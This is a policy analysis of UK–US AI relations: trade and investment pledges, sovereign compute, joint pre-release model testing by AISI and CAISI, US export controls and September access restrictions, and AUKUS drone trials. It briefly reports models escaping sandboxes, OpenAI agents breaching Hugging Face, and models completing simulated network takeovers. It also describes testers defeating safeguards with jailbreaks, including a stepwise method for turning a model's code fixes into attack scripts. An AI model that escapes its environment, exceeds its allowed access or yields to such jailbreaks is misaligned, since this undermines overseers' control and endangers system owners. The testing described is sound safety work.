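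At the end of October, Kirkwood said the deal had been only partly revived, with no agreement on the digital services tax or online safety. Campaigners have asked Burnham to extend the tax to AI companies, in a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). By early December there was another dispute, over a British proposal to make streaming subscribers pay the television licence fee.

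Piper suggests that the United States may have linked AI to food and tax because Britain has little to offer on technology itself, or because it was aggressively seeking concessions on several matters at once. The second explanation fits the sequence of events better. Both countries lost little when the United States suspended a memorandum that committed no money, and Britain kept the tax. The tariff threat put British exporters' sales at risk, and an offer to talk followed within two months. Britain had also changed prime minister by then, so the threat may not have been the only reason for the offer.

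None of these moves affected Britain's supply of chips or cloud services. In this dispute, American leverage came mostly from the size of the American market, an advantage any large economy can use against a smaller one. Farrell and Newman describe a different kind of power, which Washington has come closest to using against Britain over access to models.

### Whether Britain gave away too much

Critics argue that Britain has tied itself more closely to suppliers it cannot control. Just Security calls the deal a "premature" sacrifice of sovereignty. It argues that Britain was in a relatively strong position, with excellent researchers, useful public data and no need to distance itself from the European Union, but negotiated as if it were weak. It warns that American companies will crowd out British ones or buy them, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and gain access to British health data.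 Kirkwood doubts that the benefits are worth the concessions Washington wants, and notes growing opposition to data centres in Britain.

Just Security is right about Britain's dependence but probably overstates its bargaining power, because American companies can hire British researchers or open laboratories in London without a deal between governments. Britain cannot give up much sovereignty just by signing a memorandum with no legal force. The greater danger is what Washington asks for in return for implementing it.

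A digital trade agreement now under negotiation could bind Britain in a way that the memorandum does not. *The Price of the Deal*, a report by the campaign coalition Trade Justice Movement, examines American trade rules that protect companies' source code and algorithms. According to AFTINET's *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*, the report warns that such rules would make it harder for Britain to require safety tests or independent audits of AI models. It also warns that a broad ban on discrimination could let American companies challenge the digital services tax, even if the agreement never mentioned the tax.

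Both organisations campaign against trade deals of this kind, and the effect of any deal would depend on its wording. For example, the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets regulators demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection. That exception would probably cover an inquiry into one dangerous model, but whether it would cover routine testing of every new model before release is less clear. If Britain wants to be able to make AISI's tests compulsory in future, it should settle this point before signing.

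In *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, the UK government promised that the deal would bring faster development of medicines, more than 5,000 potential jobs in north-east England and 120,000 advanced Nvidia chips across the country. Lentini and Adam add that regular meetings between ministers would help hold both sides to their plans, and that aligned standards would make it easier for companies to work in both countries. Their organisation represents businesses with transatlantic interests and also wants Britain to reconsider the digital services tax.

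Britain's lack of a good alternative supplier is a better argument for the deal than the government's list of benefits. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* accepts that Britain's AI ambitions depend on foreign capital, mainly American, and rules out Chinese investment as a substitute. Piper says that no European company can match the largest American ones in both technology and experience. If British researchers could not get enough compute at home, many would presumably move to where they could. This justifies buying from America, but not accepting limits on British safety law to do so, since American companies were already selling to Britain before the deal.

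### What became of the £31 billion

Companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, but the memorandum does not oblige them to spend it. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of the total and Google for £5 billion. Smaller pledges made up the rest, including £1.5 billion from the cloud company CoreWeave and £1.4 billion from the software company Salesforce. At least £1 billion came from a British company, AI Pathfinder. The total also mixes construction with running costs. About half of Microsoft's sum was for infrastructure, and Google's included research at DeepMind, some of which it would surely have paid for anyway.

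Two of the best-known projects have stalled. One is Stargate UK, OpenAI's plan to install 8,000 chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 eventually, which the company paused in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), OpenAI said it would proceed when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed, and the company was also cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies copyright as the regulatory problem. The government's list of pledges gave no sum for OpenAI, so the pause does not directly reduce the £31 billion.

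Then in October Microsoft withdrew from a data centre in Loughton, Essex, which was to hold Britain's largest AI supercomputer. The British company Nscale was building it at a cost of about £2 billion, with 23,040 Nvidia chips. Nscale had planned to open it in 2027, but grid officials did not expect to supply it with electricity until the 2030s, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. Nscale says it is still committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power. Microsoft's British chief executive said the project was a "small component" of the company's £22 billion plan, which would not change (LBC's *Microsoft still committed to £22bn UK investment despite data centre withdrawal*).

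At least part of the £31 billion may still be invested, since Microsoft stands by its plan and Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at another Nscale site in west London. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the companies have spent. The obstacles that the companies and the grid officials described were mostly British, chiefly the price of electricity and the wait for a grid connection. Ministers could do more about those than about American trade policy.

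### What makes AI "sovereign"

Politicians and companies use "sovereign AI" in at least two senses. The first is about location. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes "sovereign compute" as systems that let a country process sensitive data within its borders. The second is about control, and is the useful one for judging American leverage. In this sense, a country has sovereign AI to the extent that it can keep using the AI it needs, under its own rules, when a foreign government or company objects.

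An American cloud company might own a data centre in Britain that uses Nvidia chips and runs an American model to help hospitals read scans. It would meet a test based on location, but a test based on control would have to be applied separately to the data centre, the chips and the model.

| Part of the service | Who controls it | If Washington ordered a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Building and electricity | The owner, under British law | Britain could keep the site open |
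| Installed chips | The owner, under British law | Britain could seize them, and they would still work |
| New chips and spare parts | American suppliers | Capacity would shrink over several years |
| Cloud software | The American owner | The owner might disable it remotely within hours |
| AI model | Its American developer | The developer could withdraw it within minutes |
| Patients' data | The hospitals, but the owner may be able to read it | The data would stay in Britain, but the hospitals might struggle to use it |

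Even without a halt, US authorities could obtain the data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets them use a valid order to demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in Britain. This is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Hospitals could reduce the risk by encrypting stored records with keys that the company never holds, but the system would still have to decrypt a scan to read it.

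British ownership of the data center would not solve much either. Nscale is British, but its backers include Nvidia, and Microsoft was the only customer it had publicly announced for Loughton. The project lost its anchor tenant when Microsoft pulled out (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*).

The hospitals would gain more control from a fallback model whose weights they held, running on cloud software that British staff could operate alone. The fallback might be less accurate, and the best model with freely available weights might be Chinese, which brings other risks. But a foreign government would have much less leverage if cutting off access made the service somewhat worse instead of stopping it.

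Requiring British ownership throughout would be expensive and could backfire. *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership*, a report by the technology trade association techUK, opposes a proposed European law that would reserve the highest grades of "sovereign" cloud for companies owned and controlled from the EU. It estimates that excluding Britain would cost the British economy roughly £20–22 billion over five years, and recommends that the EU judge suppliers by technical security instead. British ministers could hardly endorse that objection while applying a similar rule to American companies. But technical checks can't remove the risk that even a perfectly secure American supplier must obey a lawful American order.

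### Whether public money changes the balance

The government set up the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with £500 million to invest in British AI companies, and later added £140 million. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and can provide up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers. Its early investments included Ineffable Intelligence, which a former DeepMind researcher founded to build AI that learns without imitating human data, and Callosum, which works on new kinds of computing hardware.

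These sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. The original £500 million would pay for about a quarter of the Loughton data centre, whose 23,040 chips would provide the million hours of chip time in less than two days. The fund cannot produce a British rival to OpenAI, and it does not guarantee that the companies it supports will stay independent. Another of its investments, Isomorphic Labs, began as a subsidiary of Google's parent company.

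The fund could still help Britain if it backs companies whose products are scarce. ASML's machines give the Netherlands influence over AI even though the country has no leading AI developer. A British company with a similarly hard-to-replace chip component or technique would give Britain more bargaining power than several good chatbots would. Few start-ups reach that position, and an American company may buy one that looks likely to, so the government would need to be willing to block the sale.

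Public compute would help sooner, because hospitals, researchers and AISI could run models on it if an American supplier withdrew, even if it had less capacity than Microsoft. It would make a cut-off less damaging, but it would not give Britain any means of pressing the United States in return.

The digital services tax raises more each year than the government first put into the fund. If ministers gave up the tax to revive the deal, they would lose £800 million a year in exchange for a memorandum that does not commit Washington to any spending.

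### What Washington needs from Britain

An asset gives Britain leverage only if ministers can withhold it without doing the country too much harm. They cannot withhold researchers, since many could move abroad. Arm, the Cambridge chip design company, looks more promising because Nvidia uses its designs in the processors that accompany its AI chips. But Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, and blocking Arm's exports would badly damage one of Britain's most successful technology companies.

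Health data is easier to withhold. UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic and medical information about half a million volunteers, whom researchers have followed for many years, and no other country could assemble an equivalent quickly. The data matters to companies developing medicines but much less to those building frontier models. The volunteers gave their information for health research, and might withdraw if ministers used it to bargain.

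British customers matter to more American companies. The digital services tax raises £800 million a year at a rate of 2%, which implies that the companies paying it earn roughly £40 billion a year from British users in the taxed businesses alone. Those companies have good reason to want access to Britain on reasonable terms, and some have influence in the White House. Britain could tax them more heavily or exclude them from public contracts, but it would risk American tariffs, and its own citizens use the companies' services every day. A threat to take such measures would be more credible if other middle powers made it too.

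New American-owned data centres in Britain might slightly improve its bargaining position. An investor can threaten to go elsewhere before it builds, but afterwards it owns expensive property that is subject to the host country's laws. Economists call this shift in bargaining power the obsolescing bargain. The effect is weaker for AI than for a mine or an oilfield, because the chips lose value within a few years and the owner can still switch off the software from abroad.

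Britain has more to offer the American government in security than in commerce. AISI finds weaknesses in American models, and the two countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on each other's work. Withholding that help would hurt the United States, but it would also make Britain less safe, so ministers are unlikely to threaten to do so over a tax. The help is more useful as a reason for Washington to keep British testers supplied with models.

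## Joint testing of models and who gets access first

British and American officials test frontier models together under a memorandum of understanding that their governments signed in April 2024. No company signed it, so AISI sees unreleased American models only if the developers let it and the White House does not object. The White House objected in September 2026 but relented within weeks after British lobbying.

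### What the memorandum covers

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, signed the memorandum for the two institutes. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes would develop a common approach to testing, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges. They intended to run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that they would "share model access", which the American announcement does not mention.

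An institute can share only the access a developer has agreed to give. The American institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. AISI has separate arrangements with the same companies.

### How a pre-release test works

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals reveal little about whether a model could answer, so testers need more access than customers get. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a "helpful only" version, which tries to answer everything, alongside the version that the public will use. The institute also wants to switch safeguards on and off, give the model extra training on particular tasks, and talk regularly with the developer's own testers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements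 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

AISI uses four main kinds of test:

- Automated questions, which another AI model marks using a guide that experts have written.
- Agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, where it has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text.
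- Red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model or to defeat its safeguards.
- Studies of whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

The automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, AISI spends another week or two on manual work, and a large jump in ability can justify several more weeks with outside experts. Developers seldom allow that long before a release, so AISI designs its tests and drafts most of the report before it receives the model.

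AISI and the developers both have secrets to protect. AISI gives each company and exercise a code name, and only staff on a named list may work on an exercise. It also wants developers to promise not to record its test questions, presumably because a company that had them could train a model to pass the tests.

The testers report their findings to the developer before release, and the developer decides how to respond. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that.

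### The joint tests of 2024

The institutes' first joint exercise went further than the memorandum required by testing a model before its release. The model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate but complementary tests covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of safeguards. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a report four weeks after it.

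The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results to find faults that might have made the model seem less able than it was. They then corrected the prompts and software, ran the full set, and reviewed the results.

In December the institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, this time without testing safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that the early version they received had trouble using software tools, so they had to adapt their own software to help it recover from errors. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's main cyberdefence body, read transcripts of the American hacking tests.

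The table compares each model's hacking scores with those of the best older model that the same institute tested. Scores can be compared only within a row because the institutes changed their methods between the two exercises.

| Model | Institute and tasks | Score | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: "apprentice" challenges | 36% | 29% |
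| o1 | US: 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK: "apprentice" challenges | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | UK: easier, "non-expert" challenges | 79% | 90% |

The American institute's tests suggested that Claude was no better at hacking than its predecessors and that o1 was better, while the British institute's tests suggested the reverse. Most of these differences could be due to chance. On the American tests, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best older model solved 14. With so few challenges, the standard error of a score like o1's is about eight percentage points. But an official who had seen only one institute's results might easily have read too much into them.

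The results for safeguards agreed much more closely. The American testers used published jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and got past Claude's safeguards in most cases. The British testers also used private jailbreaks and could routinely defeat the safeguards.

In other areas, Claude scored 57% on an American test of improving AI software, against 48% for the best older model, and 47% against 35% on a British test of general reasoning. In biology, it did significantly worse than human experts on most of the American questions, although it sometimes beat them when given specialist software. AISI did not publish its own biology findings. Secrecy is reasonable if the details would help someone make a weapon, but it means outsiders cannot check the British work in the area where a mistake could matter most.

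### Separate agreements and the tests of Mythos

More recent work has often run in parallel. In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes on the same day, but for different research. According to the announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft would work with CAISI on probing models for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse them, including shared datasets and procedures. With AISI it would study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. The announcement does not describe any joint test by the two institutes.

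CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI at the same time, and NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails.

UK AISI's best-known test is its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it,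 succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. AISI also pointed out that its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but not whether it could break into well-defended ones.

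The following month AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, this version finished the network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. Results like these made American officials more cautious about who could use such models and made AISI's tests more valuable.

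### What a second government tester adds and costs

The two institutes have seldom replicated each other's work in the strict sense of running the same tests. A second institute has mostly added a wider range of tests and expertise. In 2024, AISI had written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges itself and kept them private, so the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. The American institute could call on the National Security Agency's experts, and AISI works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

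Independence may matter more, because a developer has an interest in favourable results and a government can have political reasons to play findings down or exaggerate them. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but AISI could still publish. A British tester also has conflicts of interest, since ministers want American companies to invest in Britain, but these differ from the conflicts of the developer and the US government.

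The time joint testing takes depends on whether the institutes work at the same time or in turn. Suppose a developer hands over a model 28 days before release. If both institutes start immediately, AISI can finish and report its automated tests within two weeks, then spend the remaining two weeks on manual work. If American agencies have the model to themselves for the first 14 days, AISI may have time only for the automated tests. If they take 21 days, AISI can run those tests but will struggle to check and report the results before release. Each institute also needs its own secure computers and software, and some of the developer's attention. The two teams will sometimes find the same weakness.

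Secrets could also leak from a second institute. If AISI uses a model on the developer's servers, it doesn't hold the weights, but it does hold commercial secrets, methods for defeating safeguards and access to unusually compliant models. Someone who stole a tester's login might be able to use those models until the developer cancelled it. AISI's precautions reduce this risk but don't remove it, and the developers' own defences are also imperfect. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has warned that the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

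A second tester is probably worth this risk and expense for the most capable models, because one missed weakness could affect millions of users. One competent tester may be enough for a minor update.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it on 12 June, along with the related Mythos 5. In a House of Lords debate, one member described Fable as Mythos with guardrails (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

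The US Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explains that the letter restricted the use of the models from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. American law can treat giving a foreigner a controlled item as an export, even within the country. Anthropic apparently had less than 90 minutes to comply, which would have made checking every user's nationality nearly impossible, and it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

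The apparent cause was a jailbreak that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration about. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, a security executive, to assess the research behind it, and she thought the danger was overstated. By her account, Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems. They then asked it to fix the code and manually turned its answers, in several steps, into scripts for testing the fixes. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

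iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that 42 security specialists and executives asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including a Chinese one, had comparable abilities, and that the order deprived defenders of their best tools. Many of them worked for companies that wanted such tools. AISI's results gave them some support, since GPT-5.5 had also beaten the expected trend. They gave less support to the claim about Chinese models, which those results did not cover.

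AISI had tested both Anthropic models before their launch. A member of the Lords said AISI had found ways round their safeguards, including one that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models regardless. The member asked for a law letting AISI delay or block such a release. The minister who replied confirmed the tests but kept to the government's policy of regulating AI where people use it.

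The ban was temporary, but other allies had noticed how quickly Washington could impose it. Dutch MPs sent their government questions about the ban on 17 June, and Aerdts (2026) answered them at the end of August in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini*. Tweakers reported in *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay. By comparison, AISI was still in a privileged position in June.

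### The dispute of September and October

AISI lost part of that privilege on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than ordinary models, and only approved American organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad, as soon as possible (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

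Later that month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. The letter was accurate but somewhat reassuring. AISI could still test one leading company's best model, but it had not been given access to the latest version of the series in which it had found striking hacking ability.

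Politico reported on 24 September that this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

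A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make its own systems secure first. According to Mint, when asked to justify this, the official answered "Because they're American companies" and said it was already policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, unless American agencies had examined Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra first. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, treated the request as a change of policy.

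The White House had reversed its position by 11 October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Narayan, and Butcher says the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both accounts rely on The Telegraph, and neither mentions a written guarantee or explains whether American agencies still get access first.

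Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as better at finding software flaws and less likely to break out of test environments. Outsiders cannot easily tell how complete AISI's access to new models has been since October, because the government does not comment on which models AISI may test. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in January that the government withholds this information for commercial and security reasons, and that AISI aimed to publish its results where it could.

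### Whether Washington should test first

The American argument for getting access first has some merit. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each additional group with access makes a leak a little more likely. The argument was stronger for Mythos 5.1 than for most models because its safeguards were looser. A government that might have to defend its banks and power stations against such a model can reasonably ask for some time to prepare.

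This justifies a short head start, but not an open-ended wait. British banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that worries American officials probably exists in Britain too. AISI might also find a weakness during that time that American agencies had missed. In the remark about American companies, the official was asserting that the United States owns the technology and may decide who sees it, which is not a security argument.

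The British government replied that AI's risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. That is a good reason for AISI to test models before release, but it does not mean that AISI must start on the same day as CAISI. The government's better argument is that CAISI has a few dozen people, so AISI could wait a long time for its turn. Criminals may already be using any weakness that AISI finds after release.

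A reasonable compromise would give American agencies a fixed head start, perhaps seven days, before AISI received the model. In the 28-day example, AISI would still have three weeks. An exceptional model could justify a longer delay, but American officials would have to give a written reason each time.

### Access by goodwill, by contract and by law

AISI now tests models through voluntary arrangements with companies, so its access depends on their goodwill. A company could instead promise access in an enforceable contract, with a penalty for breaking it. The law could also secure access, either through a British statute that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, or through American rules that exempted AISI from restrictions on foreigners.

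The two American interventions in 2026 would have affected these rights differently, because the June letter was a binding order and the September message was a request.

| Basis for AISI's access | After the June order | After the September request |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Company must obey the order | Company can refuse AISI freely |
| Contract with the company | Company must still obey the order | Company would have to break its promise to AISI |
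| British law on models sold in Britain | Britain could ban the model but not obtain it | No help with Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain |
| American exemption for AISI | Company may still give access | Company may give access but does not have to |

Goodwill was not enough in September, even though Anthropic had no legal duty to comply with the White House's request. A contract might have held, because a government request does not normally excuse a company from a promise. Anthropic could have shown the White House its agreement with AISI and explained that refusing AISI access would breach it. But the administration could then have issued another binding order, and a contract would not have protected AISI from that.

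Many British politicians would prefer a law to voluntary commitments. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers to ask whether such commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Another Labour MP, Anneliese Dodds, told the Commons that AISI's tests had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and raised the idea of compulsory vetting before release (Hansard).

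A British statute could deal with that problem by letting AISI delay a model that failed its tests. It would do less to secure access if Washington objected. If the American government ordered an American company to withhold a model and Britain ordered the company to supply it, the company would almost certainly obey its own government and stop selling in Britain. Britain would then lose the product and still have learned nothing about it.

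An American exemption for AISI's testers, together with contracts that oblige the companies to give them models, is the combination most likely to have survived both episodes. The exemption would have allowed Anthropic to keep AISI's access open in June, and a contract would have given it a reason to do so in September. Washington could still withdraw the exemption, but it would have to do so openly instead of making a private request to two companies. The contracts would need to cover every frontier model that a company gives to outside users in any country, or they would miss the next model offered only to Americans.

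## Military and intelligence cooperation

British and American forces have tested jointly built AI since 2023, mostly alongside Australia. In the best-documented trials, drones and aircraft from the three countries exchanged data and AI models. A separate British–American partnership, which Burnham announced in September 2026, appears to have no published agreement or budget. Closer integration could help the two countries protect undersea cables and find hostile submarines sooner. It could also make Britain responsible for strikes that an American system recommended and British officers could not check.

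### The existing channels

The Five Eyes countries share intercepted communications and other intelligence under arrangements that grew out of a British–American agreement of 1946. Little of their work on AI is public, though their cyber agencies issue some joint advice, including guidance in 2024 on protecting AI systems from attack. All five countries could use software to translate and sort more intercepts than analysts could read. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that Trump had told the FBI and the office that oversees American intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. American agencies will probably get the best models first. Britain would then receive intelligence produced with those models' help, perhaps without knowing which model was used or how often it made mistakes.

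The US National Technology and Industrial Base is a legal category covering the people and companies whose research and production the American military can draw on. Congress extended it to Britain in 2016, and it also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American law reserves some military purchases for suppliers inside the base, so British companies can sell the military certain goods that most other foreign companies cannot. The base has no AI projects of its own, and belonging to it does not exempt a company from export licensing, so it contributes to joint AI work only indirectly.

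Most of the publicly known joint development takes place under AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology. In *AUKUS*, an answer to Parliament, defence minister Pollard (2026) said that under the pact's agreement on AI, the partners will jointly develop autonomous and AI-enabled technology, test how dependable it is, and make their forces better able to exchange data and work together.

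### What the AUKUS trials found

Australia, the UK and the US first ran jointly developed AI on one another's autonomous vehicles in April 2023, during a surveillance mission at Upavon in southern England, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes an American exercise that the three countries took part in the following year. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a joint team retrained the AI and loaded it onto them. A human operator could use the drones to find and destroy targets on the ground.

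A three-week trial on Salisbury Plain in March 2026 was more ambitious. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), soldiers gave a group of drones an area to search, and swarming software divided the area among them. The drones scanned their sectors and sent back images. The team refined the AI models through repeated rounds of identifying and confirming targets, and engineers could retrain a model in the field and pass it to another country's forces. A shared command hub exchanged mission and sensor data in near real time. The trial ended with a series of assessed missions.

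The soldiers launched up to six drones at once, compared with two in earlier exercises. The department says the models got better at spotting targets in woodland, despite almost constant rain, but it gives no figures for accuracy or false alarms. The trial is good evidence that the three armies can exchange models and data, but it does little to show that the models would be reliable in combat.

Some work at sea has used more sensitive data. In July 2025 the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft, using data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms helped crews locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. Navies guard their recordings of submarines closely, so the partners' willingness to pool them may matter as much as the gain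 in speed.

Few of these trials have yet put equipment into service. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that Pillar II had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", according to London Loves Business. One witness had complained that companies were spending money on guesses about what the three governments wanted, UK Defence Journal reported. A month after the committee's report, the governments announced their first "signature project", which will develop payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles. They expect the first payloads to be in service from 2027, according to National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026). Each country will begin by making payloads that fit the others' vehicles. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian research institute ASPI, credits Pillar II with building useful mechanisms for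 cooperation but predicts that people will judge it by what it delivers.

### The partnership of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. It links the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had taken part in the 2024 AUKUS trial. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) lists the aims as protecting critical infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space", detecting threats, deterring adversaries, and delivering trusted, interoperable systems faster. It also reports that a British undersea drone, Excalibur, had fired a heavyweight torpedo the week before. Neither country had previously launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel.

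The partnership's legal form is unclear. The press release refers to "the launch of work" on a partnership, and *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (Stan, 2026) quotes Burnham telling the United Nations that "we are developing" one. Both phrases suggest that officials had not finished an agreement. Without a published text, nobody outside government can tell what either side has promised. Britain did publish a text for a similar partnership with Ukraine a month earlier, the non-binding *Joint Declaration of Intent* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

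Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) found no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects for the partnership. According to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, the British taskforce has its own allocation of £100 million for work on intelligence analysis, electronic warfare, military planning and autonomous systems. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces and is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, so it could probably start a joint project quickly if the Pentagon agreed to one.

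Neither government appears to have announced such a project by early December. On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a different office, which manages uncrewed systems, the central role in the Pentagon's work on autonomy for the next several years, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Britain may therefore need a second American partner for half of what the partnership is meant to cover. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced on 2 December that Arondite, a British company, would help the British taskforce run AI across the Ministry of Defence's systems.

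### What interoperability requires

Suppose a British undersea drone detects an unfamiliar vessel above a data cable, and the nearest ship that can respond is American. The two forces must first exchange the data in a form that both can use. Their systems must record position, time and type of vessel in the same way, and a confidence score must mean the same thing in both. If the British model is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence, and the American model only seven times in ten, a display that treats their scores alike will mislead both crews. AUKUS has made the most progress on this step. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) describes work towards a shared approach to the software that commands uncrewed fleets.

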